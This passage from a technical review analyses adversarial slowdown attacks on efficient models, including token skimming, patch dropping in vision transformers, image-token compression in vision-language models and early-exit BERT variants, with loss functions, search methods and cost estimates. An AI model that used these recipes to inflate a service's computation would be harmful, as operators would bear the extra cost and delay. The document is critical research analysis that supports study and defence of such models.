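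Research on early-exit models has produced mixed results on whether attacks on accuracy also reduce efficiency. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, found that existing accuracy attacks could not significantly reduce the models' efficiency. Gu and colleagues describe a later study of early-exit BERT in which three well-known accuracy attacks did slow the model down as a side effect. Neither result concerns token skimming.

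*SlowBERT* did include a baseline, which used an older attack's objective in the paper's own search. It tested both versions against BERT on MRPC. At one confidence setting, the model stopped on average after 6.6 of its 12 layers on clean text. The older objective delayed this to layer 11.3 and the new one to 11.4. The new objective was far better in other settings, but here the older one produced nearly all of the slowdown. No-Skim may contain similar cases.

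### Whether anyone would notice

Zhang and colleagues call the changes unnoticeable, which is hard to accept at the strongest settings given their own measurements. With five altered words, the similarity score for SST-2 falls to about 0.69, where 1 means identical. This figure is approximate because several of the printed values for BERT on this task repeat exactly, probably through a copying mistake. Five misspelled or replaced words in a sentence of about 20 would also be hard for a reader to miss. The claim is more believable with one or two altered words, but the ratio then rises less.

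The altered text also changes the model's answers. On MRPC, BERT's accuracy drops from 0.853 to 0.387, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. At least 46.6% of the sentence pairs must have gone from a right answer to a wrong one. Some of these may not be real errors. If the attack replaces a word in one of two matching sentences with a word of a different meaning, the sentences may no longer match, and a score based on the original labels would count the correct new answer as a mistake. But the attack would then have altered the meaning it was supposed to preserve.

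How much the lost accuracy protects a service depends on who reads the answers. An attacker who sends the requests can ignore wrong answers, and the operator does not normally know the right ones. An attack that plants altered text in a product review or a news page is more likely to be noticed, because a third party will read the model's output and may see that it is wrong. An operator who regularly checks a sample of answers by hand would also have a good chance of catching the attack.

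### What the attack costs the attacker

Gu and colleagues recommend that studies report the attacker's effort, including any failed attempts, next to the slowdown. Black-box attacks of this type take considerable effort. In black-box tests, *SlowBERT* needed an average of 28 to 97 requests, depending on the task and settings, to find one slow text.

If the altered text has no extra tokens, each use of the finished sentence adds at most 0.47 of an ordinary request's work. The attacker would have to send it about 98 times to add as much work as the service had already done during the search, which was equivalent to the 46 requests calculated above. Sending more ordinary requests would put the same load on the service with much less effort.

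The attack makes more sense when requests are limited, because a customer restricted to 100 requests a minute could impose the load of 147. It also makes more sense for a white-box attacker, who can do the whole search on a private copy of the model and send only the finished texts.

### Later work, 2024 to 2026

No-Skim has had little influence on later research on text. The 2025 survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists 25 energy and latency attacks but omits No-Skim, and the only attack on token dropping it includes targets image models. The much larger catalogue by Gu and colleagues, from September 2026, includes No-Skim but lists no released code for it, and the later attacks on token dropping it describes also target image models. Neither survey records a replication of No-Skim or a direct successor for text.

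Rathnasuriya and Yang's paper is a short research agenda whose only new attack results come from the translation test mentioned above. It is therefore not an exception, although Gu and colleagues credit it with a unified attack on early exit, token-dropping image models and models that route tokens between specialised sub-networks, at 2 to 8 times the normal cost. Rathnasuriya and Yang themselves call general black-box attacks on adaptive models "largely underexplored".

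The evidence on text comes from one skimming method, two models that only label text, and two tasks with short English inputs. The same search should in principle work against Learned Token Pruning, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

This attack may be harder to use on long prompts to generative models. Five altered words make up a fifth of a review sentence but only a tiny part of a report with thousands of tokens, so the changes would have to affect many unaltered tokens. Ranking words by masking would take thousands of requests. Some newer methods also have no ratio for the attacker to raise. *Probe and Skip*, for example, first computes a small part of the attention to find informative tokens, then uses an approximation of the feed-forward network that takes little compute to decide which tokens need the full calculation. Altered text could change which tokens such a method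 selects, but it would increase computation only if the number selected also varied with the wording.

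## Token dropping in image and vision-language models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. Most of the image classifiers discussed here split a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. They add a class token, whose final vector determines the label, much as BERT uses the marker token at the start of a text. Patches of sky or bare wall usually contribute little to the label, so several methods drop them partway through the computation. Researchers have attacked these methods more thoroughly than token skimming in text.

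### Three rules for dropping patches

ATS (Adaptive Token Sampling) scores patches by how much attention the class token gives them. The score of patch j in a layer is

S_j = A_1j × ‖V_j‖ / Σ_i (A_1i × ‖V_i‖),

where A_1j is the attention weight from the class token to patch j, and ‖V_j‖ is the magnitude of the information that patch j would pass on. The scores sum to 1. ATS lays them end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the patches that lie at R evenly spaced points. If several points land on the same patch, ATS keeps it once.

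Suppose four patches score 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and R is 4. The points are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Three of them land on the first patch and one on the third, so ATS keeps only those two patches. If every patch scores 0.25, each point lands on a different patch and ATS drops nothing.

AdaViT adds a small decision network to the layers and trains it together with the model. This network selects which patches to keep, and can also switch off individual attention heads or a layer's whole attention or feed-forward step. A penalty during training pushes the share of active parts towards a target.

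A-ViT gives each patch a halting score in every layer, h = σ(γz + β), where z is the first of the numbers that represent the patch, γ and β are learned constants, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A-ViT drops the patch at the first layer where the running total of its scores reaches 1 − τ, where τ is a small constant. If τ is 0.01, a patch that scores 0.25 in every layer is dropped after four layers, while one that scores 0.08 stays through all 12 layers because its total reaches only 0.96.

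### One loss for each rule

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked all three rules. Their attack shifts each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255, looking for the shifts that minimise

L = L_atk + λ × L_cls.

L_cls measures how far the model's label scores move from those for the original image, so it discourages changes that would alter the answer. L_atk depends on the rule under attack:

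- For ATS, it is the distance between the patch scores and a uniform distribution, averaged over the layers. Even scores make the sampling points land on different patches.
- For AdaViT, it is the squared difference between each decision and 1, the value that means "keep". It covers patches, attention heads and layer components.
- For A-ViT, it is the squared running total of each patch's halting scores. Pushing the total towards zero keeps it below the threshold.

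The search computes the gradient of L with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers L, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Including the label term changed the FLOPs by only about 1%, but accuracy fell sharply without it.

Pixels suit this kind of search much better than words. A small image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, and each can change by a tiny amount, so one backward pass gives a useful direction for changing every value. No-Skim, by contrast, had to test replacement words one by one. Designers also need smooth substitutes for keep-or-drop decisions during training, and an attacker can reuse them.

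The results are also easier to interpret than those of No-Skim, where extra word pieces may have inflated the measurements. An altered image has the same number of patches as the original, so any rise in the share of active tokens means the model pruned fewer tokens.

### The rise in computation

The main tests used DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer that needs 4.6 billion FLOPs per image without pruning. Yehezkel and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The last two columns are derived from their FLOPs figures.

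| Rule | Share of tokens active | Billion FLOPs | Rise in FLOPs | Share of the saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 0.54 → 0.88 | 3.09 → 4.20 | 36% | 74% |
| AdaViT | 0.53 → 0.75 | 2.25 → 3.27 | 45% | 43% |
| A-ViT | 0.72 → 1.00 | 3.57 → 4.60 | 29% | 100% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, so the answers would give an operator little warning.

The *DeSparsify* attack on ATS increases floating-point operations by 36%. The paper's introduction states the increase as 74%, but that figure is the share of ATS's saving that the attack removes. The two measures rank the rules in opposite orders. A-ViT loses the largest share of its saving because the attack stops it from dropping anything, but its computation rises the least because it had saved the least to begin with. AdaViT loses less than half of its saving but has the largest increase in computation.

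AdaViT resisted the attack because it used no tokens in layers 4, 10 and 12, even on ordinary images, and the attack could not reactivate those layers. The other nine layers ran on every token, which accounts for the measured share of 0.75. Doubling the permitted pixel change raised the FLOPs only from 3.27 to 3.30 billion.

Unlike No-Skim, this study included controls. Random noise of the same strength left the FLOPs almost unchanged. An ordinary attack on accuracy cut it to about 1% or less, but had no effect on ATS and little on the other two rules. Sponge examples, which raise activation values, made A-ViT drop more tokens. The increases therefore come from targeting the pruning rule, and users would not cause them by sending noisy photographs.

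The attack on ATS increased computation most for easy images. Images that normally needed about 2.7 billion FLOPs took 4.2 billion under attack, while those that needed 3.3 billion took only 3.9 billion. The attack also worked on other models and on a fourth pruning method, AS-ViT, whose computation rose by 36%.

### Memory, time and energy

Hardware measurements exist only for ATS. The available versions of AdaViT and A-ViT set dropped tokens to zero but still multiply full-size matrices, so they produce no savings on a real GPU for an attack to remove. The table's FLOPs figures for these two models are calculations of what better software could save.

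| DeiT-S with ATS | Memory (megabits) | Time (milliseconds) | Energy (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 240 | 12.8 | 2,663 |
| Attacked images | 329 | 13.8 | 4,595 |
| Ordinary images, no pruning | 277 | 10.9 | 3,020 |

The attack raised memory use by 37% and time by only 8%. The last row matters more for an operator, because it shows that the model ran faster without ATS than with it, even on ordinary images. The sampling step adds overhead, so anyone who wanted speed from this model on this GPU, an RTX 3090, would have been better off without ATS.

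The 72% rise in energy is hard to trust. In the same study, random noise raised a smaller model's energy use by 53%, although its FLOPs rose by only 7% and its running time by 2%. A stronger version of the attack on DeiT-S, which restored more of the computation, raised energy by 25%. Variation of this size between measurements could account for much of the 72% rise.

Making one of these images for ATS takes the attacker about 15 seconds of computing, and each use adds one millisecond to the victim's processing time. The attacker would have to send the image about 15,000 times before the victim's extra time matched the time spent making it.

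### Reusing a perturbation, and guessing the rule

An attacker can spread that effort over many images by reusing a perturbation. Yehezkel and colleagues trained one perturbation for all images of a class, such as one kind of animal, and a universal one for images of every class. On images not used to train the perturbations, the class-wide one raised FLOPs by 10% for ATS, 31% for AdaViT and 14% for A-ViT, while the universal one raised them by 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Both also lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points, which makes them easier to notice. A universal perturbation takes 12 to 17 minutes to create and can then be applied to new images without further search.

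The attacker also needs to know which rule the model uses. Perturbations made against ATS or A-ViT had some effect on AdaViT, but the other combinations largely failed. The three rules depend on different signals, so an image that spreads attention evenly won't necessarily lower A-ViT's halting scores.

The remedy was to train one perturbation against all three rules, choosing a rule at random at each step. For single images, this raised FLOPs by 24% for ATS, 40% for AdaViT and 27% for A-ViT. The AdaViT and A-ViT increases were close to those from dedicated attacks. This approach helps an attacker who has a shortlist of likely methods. Perturbations also transferred poorly between models with the same pruning rule, and training on several models together again helped.

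### A visible patch

Perturbing every pixel requires access to the image file. An attacker who wants to drain a delivery robot's battery usually can't change the data between its camera and its processor, but might be able to put a sticker in view. *SlowFormer*, first posted in 2023 by Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues, therefore trains a small visible square that raises computation on any image containing it.

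The square measures 64 by 64 pixels, covers 8% of the image and occupies 16 of the 196 patches. The search starts from random colours, pastes the square into the same corner of many training images, and adjusts its pixels to increase computation. A-ViT was trained to minimise a penalty that encourages early halting, so the search against A-ViT adjusts the square to maximise that penalty.

On the small version of A-ViT, the square raised computation from 3.7 to 4.6 billion FLOPs, or 24%, and removed 99% of the saving. On the tiny version, it raised computation from 0.87 to 1.26 billion FLOPs, or 45%, and removed the whole saving. Attention lets the square influence distant patches, and nearly the entire image passed through every layer. Even a square of 32 by 32 pixels, 2% of the image, removed 90% of the tiny model's saving. A square the size of a single patch removed 27%.

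The largest slowdown was on CIFAR-10, a set of simple images in ten classes. A-ViT normally saved far more computation there, using only 0.11 billion FLOPs instead of 1.26 billion because it dropped most patches by the second layer. The square raised this to 0.58 billion, which removed just 41% of the saving but made the model do more than five times its usual work.

The attack had less effect on the other rules. Computation rose by 19% to 29% with ATS, depending on the model's size, and by 42% with AdaViT. When the researchers let the square cover the whole image, AdaViT reached 4.18 billion FLOPs, short of the full 4.6 billion.

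The basic square cut the tiny A-ViT model's accuracy from 71.4% to 4.7%, which its owner would surely notice. Adding a term for correct labels to the square's training objective brought accuracy back to 68.5%, and the square still removed 92% of the saving. Squares trained only to cause wrong labels usually made the models do less work, possibly because a very conspicuous square draws attention away from the other patches, which the model then drops.

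Navaneet and colleagues pasted the square into image files and counted FLOPs, but did not measure power. Each digital square also kept the size and position it was trained with, whereas a printed sticker would have to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In August 2026, the survey by Goyal and colleagues still listed physical and black-box attacks on these models as unexplored.

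### Compressing images for a language model

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, and an ordinary language model processes them together with the tokens of the question. Most of the tokens usually come from the image. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, uses 576 tokens per picture, and Qwen2.5-VL accepts up to about 16,000 for several images or a video.

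Compression methods discard most image tokens. VisionZip and VisPruner do this before the tokens reach the language model, keeping the highest-scoring ones and sometimes merging others into them. FastV drops image tokens at an early layer of the language model, ranking them by the attention they receive from the last token of the question. PDrop and SparseVLM drop tokens at several layers.

*AgilePruner* (2026) reports that cutting 576 image tokens to 64 on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters reduced computation from 3.14 to 0.48 trillion FLOPs, a factor of 6.5. The time per question fell only from 172 to 115 milliseconds, a factor of 1.5. An attack that completely cancelled the compression could therefore multiply FLOPs by up to 6.5, but the user would wait only about 1.5 times as long.

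Most of the token-dropping methods that researchers have attacked keep a fixed number or share of the tokens, so an attacker cannot prevent the reduction. If FastV keeps 20% of 576 tokens, 116 remain whatever the picture shows. In models that accept several image sizes, a larger picture can still leave more tokens, but a service can check an image's dimensions before processing it.

### Attacks that change the answer

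Even when a model keeps a fixed number of tokens, an attacker can influence which ones it keeps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, built an attack called CAA that alters only the parts of an image that the model scores as least important. The changes raise the scores of those parts above the scores of the parts that contain the answer, so compression discards the useful tokens. Without compression, later layers can still identify the useful tokens, and the model gives a mostly correct answer for the same image.

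In one test, LLaVA answered questions about pictures while FastV kept 20% of the image tokens. Accuracy on the altered pictures was 92.0% without compression and 36.3% with it. On unaltered pictures, compression lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 88.4%. The attack was stronger when FastV kept fewer tokens: accuracy on altered pictures was 60.5% with half the tokens and 15.9% with a tenth. A black-box version adds a border to the picture and requires no knowledge of the target model or its settings. It worked less well but still caused many errors.

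CAA does not increase the computation a request needs, but it could still affect availability indirectly. Some systems keep a smaller share of tokens when they are busy, so the same image might pass a test when load is low and fail when load is high. An operator who responds by turning compression off loses its savings on every request.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAGE, an attack that requires access only to the image encoder, which is often public. The attacker does not know how many tokens the model will keep, so CAGE weights the damage to each token by that token's chance of being kept across a range of likely token budgets. It also raises the scores of the most damaged tokens so that compression keeps them. The aim is again to make the model give a wrong answer. *Still There,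 No Longer Seen* (2026), a later study of failures caused by compression, lists CAA and CAGE as the existing attacks in this area.

### Budgets that vary with the picture

Most published attacks that make vision-language models more expensive to run do so by lengthening the answer. *ChronoPatch* (2026) delays the end of the response, and VLMInferSlow also makes models write more. Neither needs to defeat image compression. In video models, compression may even make attacks harder. According to *VidDoS* (2026), combining features across frames tends to filter out perturbations that appear in only one frame, so an attack has to work across many frames.

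Newer compression methods are more promising targets for a cost attack because the number of tokens they keep depends on the image. *DyMU* (2025) merges fewer tokens in complex images than in simple ones, since a fixed reduction removes too much from complex images and too little from simple ones. E-AdaPrune, the method in *Energy-Driven Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), sets a token budget for each image. On one set of science questions, it kept an average of 76.5 tokens for simple cases, compared with 114.5 under a fixed budget with the same overall average, and kept more than the fixed budget for hard cases. *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (2025) adapts the token count earlier, when the image is divided into patches, by using large patches for plain areas and small ones for detailed areas.

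DeSparsify and SlowFormer exploit rules of this kind. An attacker may not need gradients against a method that measures visible detail, because adding fine texture to a plain background would probably make the model keep more tokens. As of December 2026, no published attack appears to have raised the token budget of a vision-language model in this way. The evidence that altered images can defeat token dropping comes from image classifiers, and nearly all of it from attackers who knew the model and its pruning rule.

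## Early exit: how the stopping rule works and how inputs defeat it

Early exit skips whole layers, whereas token skimming reduces the computation within each layer. An early-exit model has a small classifier after each layer or block of layers, and each classifier can label the text on its own. The model checks the classifiers in turn against a stopping rule, and once the rule is satisfied, it returns the answer and skips the remaining layers. To slow the model down, an attacker looks for wording that keeps the rule unsatisfied until the last layer.

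Every layer of a BERT model requires about the same amount of computation, so a text that normally exits after layer 4 of 12 requires about three times as much if it runs through all 12 layers.

### Confidence, agreement and forecasts

The simplest rule stops when a classifier is confident. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, measured confidence by entropy:

H_i = −Σ_c p_i(c) ln p_i(c),  stop if H_i < S,

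where p_i(c) is the probability that the classifier after layer i gives to label c, and S is a threshold. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69, a 65–35 split 0.65 and a 91–9 split 0.30. If S is 0.4, the model continues past the first two and stops at the third. A higher threshold makes the model faster and less accurate.

DeeBERT cut BERT's running time by up to about 40% with little loss of quality. On film reviews, a reduction of that size lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The time saved grew in proportion to the number of layers skipped, so layer counts are a reasonable substitute for running time in these models.

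A classifier in a low layer can be confident and wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, therefore proposed PABEE, a rule that waits until several classifiers in a row agree. It keeps a count:

count_i = count_{i−1} + 1 if classifiers i and i−1 choose the same label, otherwise 0;  stop if count_i = t.

The number t is the model's patience. The count is 0 at the first layer, so the earliest possible exit is after layer t + 1. With a patience of 6, a 12-layer model always runs at least 7 layers, so an attack can make it run at most 12/7, or about 1.7, times its normal number of layers. An entropy rule sets no such minimum, so if a text normally exits after the first layer, an attack could make the model run 12 times as many layers.

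At this patience, PABEE ran ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, 1.57 times as fast and raised its average score on the GLUE tasks from 84.4 to 85.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain partly to "overthinking". On MRPC, the news-sentence task, ALBERT became more confident through its last layers, but its error rate rose after layer 10.

At each exit, PastFuture (2021) combines the predictions of the exits already passed with an estimate of what later exits would predict, according to *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023). An entropy threshold again controls how early it stops. Coalson and colleagues set PastFuture to run about twice as fast as the full model and DeeBERT about 1.5 times as fast.

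### Efficacy

*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score called efficacy to compare early-exit models of different designs. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of inputs that have exited against the share of the model's full computation used so far. It is close to 1 when most inputs exit almost at once and close to 0 when nearly all of them run to the end.

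For a 12-layer model with an exit after every layer, the usual way of estimating the area gives approximately

efficacy = (12.5 − d) / 12,

where d is the average exit layer. An average exit at layer 6.5 gives 0.50. The lowest possible score is about 0.04 because of the way the estimate rounds the curve. In *SlowBERT*, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.041 for a model that used all 12 layers on every text.

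The formula is useful because a loss of efficacy looks larger than the slowdown it represents. When efficacy falls by 90%, from 0.50 to 0.05, the average exit moves from layer 6.5 to layer 11.9, which is 1.8 times the work. The speed-up is 12/d, or roughly 1 / (1 − efficacy), so it rises with efficacy. Coalson and colleagues describe it as the inverse of efficacy, which cannot be right.

### DeepSloth, the first attack on early exits

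Hong and colleagues designed the DeepSloth attack for image classifiers. For every exit, it measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, which gives each label the same probability. It then changes each pixel by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, to reduce the sum of these distances. A uniform prediction has the highest possible entropy and the lowest possible confidence, so the attack works against both kinds of threshold.

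The attack removed 90% to 100% of the models' efficacy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut the efficacy of a network based on VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.01. It also cut accuracy from 88% to 13%, but a version that favoured the correct label kept accuracy at 81% while still reducing efficacy to 0.02. An attacker could therefore raise the operator's costs while users saw mostly correct answers.

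The attack can do more damage when a model is divided between a small device and a remote server. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends an image to the server only if the stopping rule is not met there. Hong and colleagues estimated that the round trip takes about 11 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, the device normally sent only 5% of images, so the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the average delay rose about twentyfold, to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, the device already sent 67% without an attack, so the average delay rose only from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds.

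The paper's abstract gives the increase in latency as 1.5 to 5 times. But in the main text, those numbers match the ratio of the victim's added delay to the 2 milliseconds of computing the attacker needed for each image. For CIFAR-10, the added delay was 10.5 milliseconds, about five times the attacker's computing time.

A single perturbation for all images had a much weaker effect, reducing efficacy by 3% to 21% of its normal value. Random noise reduced it by at most about 3%. DeepSloth images also cut the average saving of SkipNet, which skips individual blocks and has no exits, from about 50% to 32%.

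### Confident mistakes exit early

An ordinary accuracy attack pushes a model towards a wrong label. If it succeeds at an early layer, the classifier there may be confident enough in the wrong answer to stop the model at once. Hong and colleagues found that one such attack raised the VGG-16 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85 while cutting its accuracy to 10%. In a more extreme case, Chen and colleagues found that HotFlip, an older accuracy attack on text, raised the speed-up of a RoBERTa model with DeeBERT exits from 2.09 to 6.48 on one task.

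Some attacks designed to change a model's label also make early exit less effective. In Coalson and colleagues' tests, TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes, lowered PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19 on one task. Chen and colleagues found that DeeBERT's speed-up on MNLI fell from 1.40 to 1.18, a loss of more than half of the gain in speed. One likely reason is that many text attacks stop searching as soon as the label changes, which can leave the model close to undecided between the old and new labels.

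### How WAFFLE searches for slow text

WAFFLE, the attack by Coalson and colleagues, applies DeepSloth's idea to words. It gives each altered text x′ a score for how undecided the exits are:

s(x′) = (1/K) × Σ_i [1 − |F_i(x′) − u| / (N − 1)],

where K is the number of early exits, F_i(x′) holds the label probabilities at exit i, u is the uniform distribution, N is the number of labels, and |·| adds up the absolute differences. Coalson and colleagues print a sum over the exits, but the range from 0 to 1 that they state implies an average. With two labels, an exit that is split 91–9 contributes 0.18 to this average, one split 65–35 contributes 0.70, and one split 50–50 contributes 1.

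The search uses an existing attack on accuracy but replaces its goal with this score. The version based on TextFooler ranks the words by leaving out one at a time, as the gray-box version of No-Skim does, then replaces them in that order. It accepts only synonyms of the same part of speech and uses a separate language model to reject any that change the sentence's meaning too much. It stops when the score passes a chosen threshold; otherwise, it returns the best text it has found. A second version, based on A2T, uses gradients to rank the words and is faster but weaker.

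Coalson and colleagues use the TextFooler version to represent a black-box attack because it needs no gradients. But it needs the probabilities at every exit, which a service would not normally return, so an attacker who sees only the final answer or the response time could not compute this score directly.

### What the attack achieved on text

The tests covered seven GLUE tasks: RTE, MRPC, SST-2 (film reviews), MNLI (which, like RTE, tests whether one sentence implies another), QNLI (whether a passage answers a question), QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English). DeeBERT used BERT as its base model, while PABEE and PastFuture used ALBERT. The table gives efficacy before and after the stronger, TextFooler-based attack. Some combinations have no results.

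| Task | DeeBERT | PABEE | PastFuture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.17 |
| MRPC | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.15 |
| QNLI | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.07 |
| QQP | 0.36 → 0.22 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.25 |
| MNLI | – | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.05 |
| CoLA | 0.34 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.08 | – |
| SST-2 | – | 0.37 → 0.08 | – |

Converted to the number of layers run, these results are slowdowns of about 1.2 to 1.8 times. The largest slowdown was for PastFuture on MNLI, where almost no text exited early under attack. Accuracy in that test fell from 86% to 45%.

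Coalson and colleagues also timed DeeBERT on a V100 GPU. Running time rose by 21% to 38% across five tasks. On MRPC it rose by 38%, from 7.78 to 10.70 seconds, close to the 36% expected from the average exit layers. On QNLI it rose by only 25%, compared with an expected 38%.

One film review shows how WAFFLE defeats PABEE. The original reads "it's a cookie-cutter movie, a cut-and-paste job", and the model stops after layer 7. That is the earliest exit a patience of 6 allows, so the first seven classifiers must have chosen the same label. When WAFFLE replaces "movie" with "cinematography" and "job" with "worked", the model runs all 12 layers, 1.7 times as many.

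The attack could achieve this without making every classifier undecided. If the classifier after layer 7 disagrees with the one before it, the count returns to zero and cannot reach 6 by the final layer. A disagreement at layer 6 also delays the exit to layer 12. A disagreement at layer 3 adds only two layers unless another disagreement follows, because the count can reach 6 at layer 9.

### Grammar and the word "unable"

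Coalson and colleagues looked for common features in 100 texts altered to slow DeeBERT on QQP. They found that 84% had a subject that did not agree with its verb or predicate, and 31% had a changed name. They argue that BERT relies on agreement and names, and that its training data rarely contained such errors, so its classifiers become less certain.

However, the two features are not enough to cause a slowdown. Texts from the ordinary TextFooler and A2T attacks had similar errors but slowed the models far less. The bad grammar may come from replacing words one at a time, while WAFFLE's scoring selects the replacements that leave the classifiers' predictions uncertain. The analysis does not include clean text or text with random synonym changes, which would be useful comparisons.

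In 100 texts each from MNLI and QQP, the share of words changed had no visible relation to the number of added layers either. This may be partly because the search stops early on texts that are easy to slow down and keeps changing words in harder ones. Chen and colleagues instead limited the share of words that could be changed. Changing up to 3% of the words removed about 70% of DeeBERT's saving, and changing up to 10% removed about 90%.

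A single word can also slow the model on many texts. Coalson and colleagues put each of 1,000 random words in front of a tenth of the SST-2 test sentences and found that "unable" slowed the model most. Placed once before every test sentence, it reduced efficacy by 9% and accuracy by 14%. Three copies reduced efficacy by 18% but accuracy by only 3%.

This trigger is easy to use but has a weak effect. If the starting efficacy was near PABEE's 0.37, a relative loss of 9% would make the average exit about 0.4 of a layer later, adding roughly 5% to the computation. The extra word would add a little more by lengthening the text.

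### Transfer to models the attacker cannot see

An attacker without access to the target model can train a similar one, search for text that this copy processes slowly, and send that text to the real service. Coalson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of copy, which differed from the target in their random starting point, base model or stopping rule.

When the attacker's model and the target differed only in their random start, the altered texts kept between a third and three-quarters of their effect. With PastFuture on RTE, the attack lowered efficacy from 0.47 to 0.11 on the attacker's copy and from 0.50 to 0.25 on the target. When the stopping rule differed but both models used BERT, texts made to slow PABEE lowered PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.29. The attack transferred less well between other pairs. For example, texts made against DeeBERT lowered PABEE's efficacy on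 RTE only from 0.22 to 0.19.

The attack transferred unevenly between base models. Texts made on a BERT model with PABEE barely affected an ALBERT model with the same rule on RTE and QQP, where efficacy fell by 0.01 and 0.02, but on MNLI they cut efficacy from 0.28 to 0.16. The ordinary TextFooler attack, aimed at an ALBERT model with PABEE, produced nearly the same fall, from 0.28 to 0.17. Much of the effect that transfers between base models may therefore come from general damage to the text rather than from the search for inputs that slow the model.

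Chen and colleagues also found that attack texts transferred more easily between models that shared a stopping rule, base model or tokeniser. In their tests, texts made on one model removed between 10% and 55% of another model's saving from early exit.

### Attacks on agreement

DeepSloth's objective has a weakness against PABEE: classifiers that are almost undecided, for example split 55–45, still satisfy the stopping rule if enough of them in a row lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *SlowBERT*, using BERT on MRPC with a patience of 5. DeepSloth's objective moved the average exit from layer 6.99 to layer 6.83, so the model ran slightly faster, while *SlowBERT*'s attack moved it to layer 11.43.

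*SlowBERT* scores a text mainly by the layer at which it exits:

score = 100 × P − D_P,

where P is the exit layer and D_P is the cross-entropy between the prediction at that exit and a uniform distribution. Any change that delays the exit by a layer scores higher than one that does not. The second term chooses between texts that exit at the same layer, favouring the one closest to undecided. The attacker doesn't need to know the stopping rule, only where the model stopped, which response time can reveal.

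WAFFLE nevertheless slowed PABEE with a score based on uniform predictions. PABEE's patience setting of 6 may have helped. In *SlowBERT*, the DeepSloth objective worked better as patience increased, moving the average exit on film reviews from layer 8.26 to layer 10.34 at a patience of 7. A longer run of nearly uniform predictions has more chances to include a disagreement.

The largest slowdown came from a confidence rule. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, ALBERT used an average of 1.89 layers on ordinary film reviews. *SlowBERT* raised this to 8.97, or 4.7 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives the worst case as 4.57 times. With a patience rule set to 3, the attack raised the average for the same model and task from 4.32 to 9.21 layers, a factor of 2.1. The model used about nine layers under attack with either rule, so the slowdowns differ almost entirely because it used fewer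 layers on ordinary text with the confidence rule.

SAME, the attack by Chen and colleagues, includes a separate objective to keep consecutive exits from agreeing. It assigns each exit a target label, which is the exit's most likely label unless that matches the previous exit's target, in which case SAME uses the second most likely. Consecutive targets therefore always differ, and the attack searches for text that moves the predictions toward them. SAME combines this objective with a term that favors uniform predictions, and it adjusts the weight on each layer as the exit point moves so that the search concentrates on layers the text has not yet reached.

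By changing at most 10% of the words, SAME removed about 80% of the savings from early exit on average over eight tasks. On film reviews, it cut the speed-up of a BERT model with PABEE from 1.98 to 1.08, while the agreement objective alone cut it to 1.15. The changes can be as small as turning "but" into "bujt", which in one published review hid the word that signals a contrast between the two halves of the sentence. An accuracy attack on the same review left "but" alone and misspelled "deeper".

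The base model made a large difference. On film reviews, a word-level attack cut DeeBERT's speed-up from 2.40 to 1.10 when it was built on BERT, but only from 2.31 to 1.63 when it was built on RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's longer training on more text made it more resistant. Depth mattered less. SAME removed 89% of the saving from 24-layer BERT models and 93% from 12-layer ones.

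### Whether complex rules are easier to attack

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex stopping rules are more vulnerable, with PastFuture the worst affected, then PABEE, then DeeBERT. PastFuture loses the most efficacy in absolute terms, but it also had the highest efficacy before the attack, because they set it to run faster than the other two. The share of efficacy lost is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the order depends on the task and the base model.

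| Test | DeeBERT | PABEE | PastFuture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, main tests | 68% | 63% | 67% |
| QQP, main tests | 39% | 54% | 52% |
| RTE, all on BERT | 66% | 64% | 77% |
| QQP, all on BERT | 44% | 54% | 48% |

The first two rows compare a BERT model with two ALBERT models, so they don't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of the base model. The last two rows come from the transfer experiments, in which all three rules ran on BERT. PastFuture loses the most on RTE, and PABEE loses the most on QQP.

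Chen and colleagues found DeeBERT and PABEE about equally vulnerable, though DeeBERT, which has the simpler stopping rule, did slightly worse in their tests. On BERT, their word-level attack removed 90% of DeeBERT's saving and 86% of PABEE's, averaged over the GLUE tasks, and the character-level attack removed 88% and 78%.

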